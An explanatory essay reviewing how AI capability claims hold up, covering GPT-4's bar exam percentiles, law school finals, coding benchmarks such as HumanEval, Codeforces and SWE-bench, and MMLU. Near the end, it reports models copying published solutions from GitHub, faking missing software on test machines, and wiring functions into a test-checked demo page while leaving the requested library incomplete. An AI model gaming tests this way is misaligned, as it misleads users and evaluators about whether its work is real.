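February is an odd choice. Most law students graduate in the spring and sit the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were repeaters. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed there, against 62% of first-timers. On the Illinois charts, the middle candidate scored about 264 in February and 282 in July, so it takes a much lower score to rank near the top in February.

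Martínez worked out where GPT-4's 298 would fall in other groups.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures, like the February ones, come from an older Illinois chart. Martínez had no chart for the last two rows and estimated the distribution of scores by assuming that it was normal (a bell curve). This requires the average score and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average.

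First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice part. Examiners scale the written parts to have about the same average, so the average total is 2 × 143.8 = 287.6. The standard deviation follows from the pass rate. If a share of candidates falls below a score x, and a bell curve puts that share below z standard deviations from the average, then

standard deviation = (x − average) / z.

Martínez used New York's pass mark and pass rate for this. His results imply that about 31% of first-timers score below 270. On a bell curve, 31% of people are more than half a standard deviation below the average, so half a standard deviation is about 287.6 − 270 = 17.6 points, and a whole one is about 35. GPT-4's position is then

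(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

standard deviations above the average, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

Out of every 100 first-time candidates, 62 score below GPT-4, but 31 of those fail. GPT-4 therefore outscores 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. The paper's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which its table lists for a score of 300.

The 15th percentile for written work is less reliable. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written parts, half of the usual pass mark. GPT-4 scored 140, only five points higher, so the cutoff excluded most of the people it had beaten. But a candidate with 130 on the written parts and 150 on multiple choice passes with 280 and should be included. Martínez admits that the assumption behind the cutoff is implausible and expects the errors on the two halves of the exam to cancel out. They probably don't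 cancel fully, because some of the excluded candidates passed with worse essays than GPT-4's, so the true figure is likely to be somewhat higher than the 15th percentile.

The right reference group depends on the purpose. First-time takers are the group to use when comparing GPT-4 with law graduates, and candidates who passed are the group to use when choosing between GPT-4 and a newly qualified lawyer. It is hard to justify using February candidates to represent test takers in general. A fair summary is that GPT-4 passed with a somewhat better score than the typical candidate.

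Even that is a weaker measure of people's ability than a percentile usually is. As Martínez points out, bar candidates gain little from scoring above the pass mark, whereas a higher score on the law school admission test can get them into a better school. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes a comparison with a military fitness test, in which people who need to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster, even if they could.

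The reanalysis also lowers GPT-3.5's percentile, from the 10th that OpenAI reported to about the 2nd among first-time test takers. GPT-4 still placed about 60 percentile points higher, an improvement Martínez calls impressive.

### Checking the score itself

Martínez then repeated the multiple-choice test using ten combinations of prompt and temperature, each run five times. Katz and colleagues had used six combinations and run each three times. GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% in the original test, and temperature made no significant difference.

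The prompt made a larger difference when he varied it more. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with only the words "Please answer the following question" before each question, and 79.5% with instructions about the exam, a set format and several solved examples. These results scale to about 150 and 164 points. If the written parts stay at 140, the total rises from 290 to 304, both passing scores, and GPT-4 moves from about the 53rd percentile of first-time takers to the 68th.

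A few solved examples seem a reasonable equivalent of the weeks or months that students spend learning what bar questions look like. An ordinary user who types a legal question into a chatbot is in a situation closer to the 70.9% condition.

Martínez could not repeat the essay marking in the same way, and he has three objections to how Katz and colleagues did it:

- Official graders work from a detailed guide to each question. Katz and colleagues report no such guide. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from real candidates, and the examiners who publish those don't say what marks they received.
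- Official graders train for the job. The two authors were experts in law but did not report any training in marking bar exams.
- Official graders first mark the same 30 essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare results until they apply the same standard. The two authors knew that they were marking a model's work.

Katz and colleagues concede that they could not reproduce the official process. They say they marked conservatively and debated each score, and that outside lawyers who looked at samples gave the same marks or higher. They also published all the answers so that readers can judge them. This is a good defence of the pass, given the size of the margin, but a weak defence of any percentile, because percentiles are much more sensitive to small changes in marks. Martínez calculates that taking 9 points off the written score would move it from the 42nd percentile of first-time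 takers to the 24th.

The conversion from marks to points may also have made GPT-4's written score too high or too low. Its 84 and 56 points are exactly 4.2/6 of the 120 and 80 available. Real examiners rescale written marks to match the multiple-choice scores, so the value of a 4.2 depends on how everyone else did. If the average candidate also got 4.2, it would be worth about 144. If the average was 3.5, it would be worth a good deal more. All the percentiles for GPT-4's written work, including the low ones, are based on an unscaled score of 140.

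In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito, who co-wrote the original paper, stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point explains why February is the right month. The July chart that Martínez used also predates the pandemic, so the pandemic is no reason to prefer either chart. The abstract of Katz and Bommarito's final version, published in 2024, compares GPT-4 with the pass mark and mentions no percentile.

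### GPT-4's other exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on more than 30 other exams and published the results alongside the bar score. They vary enormously.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 88th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 63rd | 99th |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th |
| AP Biology | 62nd–85th | 85th–100th |
| AP US History | 74th–89th | 89th–100th |
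| AP Calculus BC | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Language | 14th–44th | 14th–44th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

AP exams are tests that American high-school students take for college credit. They are graded from 1 to 5, so many students share each grade, and each grade covers a range of percentiles. GPT-4 got a 2 in English Literature. About 8% of students did worse, and 78% did better.

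GPT-4 passed the bar exam but wrote about literature worse than most of the teenagers who took the AP exam. Martínez uses this to cast more doubt on its bar essay scores. On the three exams he chose for their writing (GRE Writing and the two AP English exams), GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, yet on the bar essays it supposedly went from very poor to average. This is a limited reason for suspicion, because AP US History also includes essays and GPT-4 got the top grade in it. Bar essays reward candidates for stating rules and applying them to facts, which is probably closer to a history exam than to analyzing a poem.

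The rows are also hard to compare because each percentile is relative to a different group of test takers. LSAT takers hope to go to law school, while bar candidates have mostly finished it. Scoring higher than 88% of LSAT takers may well reflect the same level of ability as scoring higher than 62% of bar candidates.

Medical exams show a similar jump between the two models. The study *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* tested both models on three sittings of Germany's written medical licensing exam. The pass mark is about 60%, and students averaged 76%. GPT-3.5 got 58% of the questions right overall and passed one sitting, with 61%. GPT-4 got 85% right and passed all three. OpenAI also tested the models on a self-assessment programme for doctors, on which GPT-3.5 scored 53% and GPT-4 scored 75%.

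GPT-4 beat the average student by about 9 points on German medical exams and by about 8 on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. In both fields, GPT-3.5 was already well above chance in 2022 but failed, and the next model, GPT-4, clearly passed. Whether such scores predict how well a model would do the work of a doctor or a lawyer is a separate question.

### Law school finals, 2023 to 2026

Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have tested OpenAI's models on their own final exams, grading the answers on the same curve as their students' work. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* reports the results for spring 2025.

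| Model | When tested | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | three semesters before spring 2025 | from B+ down to D |
| o3 | spring 2025 | three A+, one A, one A−, two B+, one B |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | two A+, five in the A range, one B+ |

A later version of the model that passed the bar exam thus performed like a mediocre law student. Reasoning models were the first to reach the top of the class, up to two years after the headlines about the bar exam.

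Two of o3's low grades had simple causes. In administrative law, its training data predated the Supreme Court decision that overruled *Chevron*, the central case on how far courts should defer to government agencies. In secured transactions, the professors forgot to give it a key part of the exam instructions. When they gave o3 all 70,000 words of class notes for one course, it did slightly worse. The marking in 2025 wasn't fully blind, and the team planned to fix that by having the registrar paste the model's answers into the normal exam software.

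In 2026 the professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning setting. According to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, they concluded that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3, and arguably did worse once they allowed for o3's two excusable grades. They suggest that progress on legal tests may be levelling off, but say the result could be noise.

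GPT-5.5 got one fewer A+ than o3, but its worst grade was a B+, and its average was slightly higher if o3's grades are accepted as given. With eight exams each year, these differences seem more likely to be noise. The comparison does rule out another jump like the one between GPT-4-turbo and o3.

### Bar exams in other countries

In most of these exams, as in the American one, models do better on multiple choice than on essays. Brazil's bar exam has two phases, and candidates must pass the first to take the second. *LegalScore* (2025) describes the first phase as 80 multiple-choice questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a paper about a Polish legal exam, mentions earlier research in which models scored high enough on this phase to advance.

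Multiple-choice scores can also hide large differences between models. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on Taiwanese law. On more than 16,000 multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 66% and the Chinese open model Qwen3-235B scored 69%. The official marking guides for the 117 essay questions list 580 points that good answers should cover. Qwen fully covered 115 of these points and GPT-4o only 52. GPT-5 fully covered the most, 166, or 29%.

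Taiwan also shows clearly how much a pass depends on the pass mark. Future lawyers answer the same essay questions as future judges and prosecutors, although the two exams weight the subjects differently. About a third of those who reach the essay stage pass the lawyers' exam, while roughly the top 5% to 10% pass the exam for judges and prosecutors. Five of the 13 models reached the lawyers' threshold, but none reached the higher one. On the exam for judges and prosecutors, the top 3% of human candidates scored over 100 points more than the best model.

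However, the comparison with people is weak because human examiners marked the candidates' essays, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the models' essays, including their own and each other's. Chen and colleagues say their results can't show whether models would outcompete law graduates if humans did the grading.

A Thai study avoids this problem and addresses most of Martínez's objections to the marking of GPT-4's essays. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, held a mock bar exam with 42 students and legal practitioners and eight models. Three certified examiners wrote three new essay questions on civil and commercial law, so no model could have seen them. The team copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklets that the human candidates used and shuffled them together. The examiners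 had an official marking scheme and didn't know that any of the candidates were machines. Each question was worth 10 points, and the usual pass mark is 15 out of 30.

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Average of all eight models | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 13.1 |
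| Average human candidate | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

By these scores, three of the eight models passed, though the paper's text counts only two. The other five, four of them Chinese, scored between 8 and 12. The models could not use search or other tools, and each answered every question once. Of the 42 human candidates, 15 passed, and the best scored 21.

The models' scores differed most on the first question, which was about a partnership and required candidates to distinguish the rules for partners' dealings with one another from the rules for their liability to outsiders. Two models scored zero on it. A model could therefore look strong or hopeless depending on which question came up, and the test had only three questions, compared with ten in a real session.

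Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had all three examiners mark the same 15 answers. The examiners mostly agreed, but on the second question some answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, and the marking scheme doesn't cover that case. One such answer got 1 point from the first examiner, 7 from the second and 8 from the third. A difference that large on one question would be enough to fail a model with 16 points.

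These examiners were trained and had an official marking scheme, two of the three things Martínez found missing in the marking of GPT-4. The researchers left out the third, a practice round to agree on standards, to see how much the examiners would differ without it. Training and a marking scheme are evidently not enough to make essay marks precise. This is one more reason to trust the claim that GPT-4 passed, given its wide margin, more than any exact ranking of its essays.

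Long-form legal reasoning remained a key challenge for language models in 2025 despite recent advances, according to the abstract of LEXam, a benchmark of 4,886 questions from 340 law exams. The Faculty Lounge quotes the abstract in *Another Paper on AI and Law School Performance* (2025).

### The American exam in 2026

The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, which candidates first sat in July 2026, is replacing the exam that GPT-4 passed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites the NCBE's May 2026 report on the new exam's design. GPT-4's score of 297 is from the old exam and doesn't directly show how it would do on the new one.

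The old multiple-choice part continues alongside it for now. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) reports that 44,472 people took it in July 2026 and averaged 140.7 points, down from 142.4 a year earlier, and raises the possibility that AI is partly to blame. If the spread of scores stayed the same, the drop means that GPT-4's multiple-choice score from 2023 ranks two or three percentile points higher among the 2026 candidates than among those of 2025.

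## Software: from short functions to repairs in real projects

Shumer's third step is that AI could write working software by 2024. Programmers usually run tests to see whether code works, but the code can range from a three-line function to a change in a project with half a million lines. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly wrote two-thirds of the short functions in a standard benchmark, while the best model on a benchmark of real projects fixed about one reported problem in fifty.

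| Size of job | What the model gets | What it has to write | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short function | A description of a few lines | One function | HumanEval |
| Contest problem | A self-contained puzzle with limits on time and memory | A complete program | LeetCode, Codeforces |
| Repair | A problem report and the whole code of a project | Changes in the right places | SWE-bench |

### Short functions and pass@k

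*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in the programming language Python. It also introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Each HumanEval problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and the model writes the function's code. In one problem, the function must return the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2. On average, 7.7 tests check each function. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones.

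The paper also set out the usual way to estimate pass@k. A tester could simply make k attempts at each problem and count the problems with a success, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate how often a random choice of k attempts from the n would include at least one correct one:

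pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. If a model gets 4 of 20 attempts right, the formula gives 1 − 16/20, or 20%, for k = 1. For k = 5, there are 15,504 choices, of which 4,368 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 72%. The simpler formula for a known success rate p, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 67% here. It is too low on average when p is estimated.

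Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. The problems varied widely in difficulty for it; if they had all been equally hard, 100 attempts would have solved practically every one. Its chance of success on a single attempt was 90% on one easy problem, 17% on the sum of odd numbers and 0.5% on a problem about decoding scrambled text. At 0.5%, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds only about 39% of the time.

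A score for 100 attempts also depends on someone being able to tell which attempt is right. A second version of Codex, with further training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. When one of the 100 was chosen without running the tests, by taking the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%. A programmer needs good tests, not just a description of the task, to benefit from the higher figure.

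| Model | Released | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| Codex | 2021 | 28.8% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 67.0% |

The last three scores are from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. It also lists a score of 65.8% for GPT-3.5 combined with CodeT, a method that generates tests and uses them to choose among a model's attempts. Adding CodeT to GPT-3.5 raised the score almost as much as switching to GPT-4 did.

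By October 2023, HumanEval was already close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high for a benchmark to distinguish them. That month, the survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) reported that Reflexion, a method in which a model comments on its failed attempts and tries again, solved over 90% of the problems.

### Tests that wrong code can pass

A high score on HumanEval shows only that functions passed the few tests supplied. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return the numbers two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's version sorted the numbers and then converted them into a set, a Python data type that doesn't keep things in order. The numbers in the original tests happened to come out in the right order, so the function passed,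 but it returns the wrong order when both lists contain 6, 8 and 1.

The team built a system called EvalPlus to find such mistakes. For each problem, ChatGPT first wrote about 30 inputs that looked likely to cause errors. A program then made small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about 1,000 more. EvalPlus runs each input through both the model's function and a reference solution, and counts the model's function as wrong if the results differ. The added inputs raised the average number of tests per problem from under 10 to 764.

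| Model | Original tests | With the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 functions that had passed were wrong. The ranking changed as well. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests came out ahead of it on the new ones. GPT-4 kept a clear lead, so the extra tests cast more doubt on the level of the scores than on the progress between models. (The 88.4% is itself far above the 67.0% that OpenAI had reported in March, probably because the two teams used different versions of the model and different prompts.)

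Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of the 164 reference solutions, or 11%. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of any month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests included a date on the 31st.

### Contest problems

Contest problems are harder than HumanEval because the programmer has to find a method as well as code it, and a correct program fails if it runs too slowly. On LeetCode, a website where people practise for programming interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. GPT-3.5 had solved 12, 8 and 0 respectively.

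Codeforces holds live contests and gives every participant a rating, much as chess federations do. If two people have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A finishes above B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means finishing ahead about 91% of the time. Problems have ratings on the same scale.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile among human participants |
|---|---|---|
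| GPT-3.5 | 260 | below 5th |
| GPT-4 | 392 | below 5th |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

None of these models earned its rating in live contests. For GPT-4, OpenAI took 10 recent contests of about six problems each and allowed 10 attempts per problem. It then adjusted the rating as if the model kept repeating the same contest with the same result, until the rating stopped changing. It simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the ratings. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing, which counts as a rating of 0. If that share holds for GPT-4 itself, its overall rating of 392 combines these zeros with simulations that averaged nearly 800, a fairly ordinary result for a beginner. In its best contest, GPT-4 reached about 1300.

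The ratings for GPT-4o and o1 first appeared in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024. A later OpenAI paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), explains the method and adds a rating for o3. OpenAI ranked each model against the human participants in 12 contests and chose the single rating that best fitted all its ranks. GPT-4's rating was calculated differently, so the change of method may account for some of the rise from 392 to 808, but the rise from 808 to 2724 is far too large to explain that way. By the formula above, a contestant with o1's rating would finish ahead of one with GPT-4o's more than 99% of the time.

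How o3 chose its submissions also matters. OpenAI allowed 10 submissions per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. It didn't submit o3's first 10 attempts, though. It generated 1,162 attempts per problem and used a learned scoring function to pick the 10 most promising. The paper lists the outcome for every problem, 102 in all if the parts of split problems count separately, which makes it possible to see how much the selection added:

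| How o3's answers reach the grader | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | about 45% |
| Ten attempts chosen at random | about 61% |
| Ten attempts chosen by the scoring function | 72% |

On one problem only 6 of the 1,162 attempts were right, and the scoring function ranked one of those six first. The rating of 2724 therefore reflects o3 combined with a great deal of computing and a good selection method. A user who sends o3 a contest problem once gets the performance in the top row.

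In December 2024, OpenAI announced a Codeforces rating of 2727 for o3 but gave little detail. The Codeforces user raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, suspected that a model could earn such a rating without solving problems anywhere near that level. The results in the later paper largely answer this suspicion. Of the 35 problems rated 2700 or higher, o3 solved 11, including one rated 3400. It also failed a problem rated 2000, on which only one of its 1,162 attempts was right. The best human contestants still solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

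Choosing which solutions to submit made an even bigger difference at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training for contests. The model generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem and, under the same rules as the students, submitted up to 50 per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have earned 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. Later, o3 scored 396 on the same problems with the normal limit of 50.

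### How a SWE-bench task works

Most professional programming consists of changing existing code. Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, where users report faults or missing features as "issues" and programmers submit solutions as "pull requests", often with new tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark from these issues and pull requests.

SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. To qualify, a pull request had to have been accepted by the project, resolve an issue and change the project's tests. At least one of the new tests also had to fail on the code before the programmer's fix and pass after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

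A model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the project's code from before the fix, 438,000 lines on average. It must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, neither of which the model has seen. One group failed before the human fix and passed after it. The other, typically about 50 tests, passed both before and after, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The human fixes changed about 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the difficulty is finding the right lines among hundreds of thousands.

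In 2023 no model could take in that much text. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a keyword search to find files that seemed relevant to the issue, put them in the prompt and had the model write its patch in one go. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks, partly because the search, with a typical limit on length, missed every relevant file in almost half of them. When the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, it still solved only 4.8%, and hiding the irrelevant parts of those files raised this to 5.9%. With the keyword search, fewer than half of Claude 2's patches were in a form that the grader could apply.

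### What scaffolds added

Like a programmer, a model does badly at fixing a bug if it can't run the program or open a second file. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and repeated attempts, so that it can search the project, open a file, change it, run the code, read the error message and try again.

*Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) describes two early scaffolds. MAGIS divides planning and coding among several agents with different roles. SWE-agent, from the Princeton group that built SWE-bench, gives a single model an interface designed for it, with commands for finding and editing code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of SWE-bench with keyword search and 12.5% with SWE-agent, an almost tenfold increase. When both models used keyword search, Claude 3 Opus solved only twice as many problems as Claude 2, although it is a much stronger model.

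OpenAI also suspected that some of the tasks were unfair. It had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each task, and in August 2024 its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced a subset of 500 tasks that had passed this check. AI companies soon quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified instead of the original. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o1-preview beat GPT-4o on it by 8.1 points, o1 beat o1-preview by 8.6, and o3 beat o1 by 22.8. OpenAI gave o3's score as 71.7% when it announced the model in December 2024.

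The rise from 2% to 72% in 14 months is the most striking in this part of the record, but the two scores come from different test conditions. Claude 2 wrote one patch per task without running any code, and some of the tasks were impossible. By the time of o3, models could work step by step with tools, and OpenAI had removed many of the unfair tasks. Better models, better scaffolds and an easier test all contributed, and the published scores aren't enough to separate their effects cleanly. The 22.8-point gap between o1 and o3 is better evidence of progress in the models, since both were tested on the same 500 tasks within a few months.

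### Tests that reject correct code

After o3, progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

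It ran o3 on every task 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for things the task description never mentions | 18.8% |
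| Other faults | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% |

In one task, a user of the Python tool pylint reports that it ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name. A model that solves the problem correctly but gives its function a different name fails before the tests run. In another task, the original pull request fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The description given to the model covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

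These faults limit the score a model can honestly reach. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 and all the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. But models did pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is one sign that models had seen the repairs in their training data.

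OpenAI's audit looked at tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it could find tests that reject correct code. It was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong code, because o3 would usually have passed those. SWE-bench Verified may therefore have given models too little credit on some tasks and too much on others.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible commercial motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better than they are. That motive is a reason to check OpenAI's evidence, which is easy to do. OpenAI named the tasks in its examples and the code is public, so anyone can confirm that pylint's tests load a function the issue never mentions.

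### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety explains its own switch in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which reports that the public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, compared with 500 tasks in the earlier benchmark, all in Python. The new tasks also involve longer code changes and come with written requirements.

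Within eight months the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI published another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated review had flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers had flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall. Models must have passed many of these tasks, since failing them all would have made a score of 80.3% impossible. Some had tests that an incomplete solution could pass.

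*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an overhaul in October 2026 that repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and retired 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work.

| Main fault | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
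| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or computer set-up decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 overstates the old benchmark's faults. For nearly half of those tasks, the team only changed the grading files, for example to run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Without the last two categories, 212 tasks had faults in their instructions or tests, which is 29% of the benchmark and very close to OpenAI's estimate.

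In one of the faulty tasks, a model had to make a security scanner list the programs installed on a Mac. If the scanner couldn't read a program's name, the test expected "Sample" for a file called Sample.app, but the instructions didn't say to remove ".app". No model had passed before the instructions mentioned this, but afterward all five systems in the comparison did. In another task, which involved adding a cache to store results for reuse, the tests were too lenient. A solution could pass them all even if its cache never stored or returned anything.

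The team usually retired a task if its tests were at fault, and did not rewrite tests to fit the instructions. When the instructions were wrong, one engineer corrected them and another, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, had to write code from the new text alone. The team accepted the correction only if that code passed the tests.

Dan and colleagues also had to deal with cheating. A leading model with internet access copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it could still solve only 237 of these after the team blocked GitHub. Other models that couldn't download software they needed made a fake version of it on the test machine. In the new set-up, models have no internet access, and the grader applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project that doesn't contain such fakes.

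| Model | All 642 remaining tasks | 51 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks. The team searched for faults by running Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and examining the failures, so they were more likely to find faults that affected one of these models than faults that affected only a rival. This may have helped Opus 5 slightly, but it can't account for much of the result, because models not used in the search also scored well over 90%. Three years after Claude 2 solved one task in fifty, the best models solved nearly all the tasks in a harder benchmark of the same kind, though these repairs too were public before the models were trained.

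Scaffolds had also become less important. When the team ran three open models in three scaffolds, the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points, and those of Inkling, the weakest model, varied by 7.5. The choice of scaffold had more effect on cost; Kimi K3 used twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

### What sound tests leave out

Tests check what a program does when it runs, but they show little about whether the code is tidy, duplicates other code, or will be easy for the next programmer to change. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 70 refactoring tasks, which require reorganising code without changing its behaviour. On tests alone, every model would have passed between 60% and 80% of the tasks. The researchers also had a language model check each solution against a list of requirements written by experts,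 such as removing code that had been replaced. When solutions had to pass both checks, the best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own scaffold, passed 48.6%. Language models are imperfect graders, but the gaps of 15 to 40 points between the two checks are too wide for grading errors alone to explain.

Tests can also distract a model from what the user wanted. In a small experiment at Microsoft, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (*Building to the Test*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 build a data table as a reusable library that other programmers could put into their own applications. Without access to the 222 tests, the models built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. When the models could run the tests as they worked, 11 of 12 attempts passed 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, the models had put at least some of the table's functions directly into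 the demonstration page that the tests checked, while the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing.

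## Graduate-level science: questions a search engine does not settle

Shumer writes that AI could explain graduate-level science by 2024. Most of the evidence for this comes from multiple-choice tests. The best known, GPQA, dates from November 2023, when the leading models were nearing the highest possible score on an older test, MMLU.

### MMLU and its faulty answer key

In 2022 and 2023 most developers measured a model's general knowledge with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI gave its models five solved examples before each question. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, about the same as the best rival language model. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 75.2% for the best earlier system of any kind. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on machine-translated questions, and in 24 of 26 languages it scored higher than any earlier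 model had in English.

Models had little room left to improve on MMLU by September 2024, when OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-4o, 92.3% for o1-preview and 90.8% for the full o1. MMLU's answer key also has mistakes. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked several thousand questions and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error. In virology, they found errors in more than half of the questions they examined. A model that knew every correct answer would lose points on many of the flawed questions, so it might score only around 94% or 95%, not far above o1-preview.

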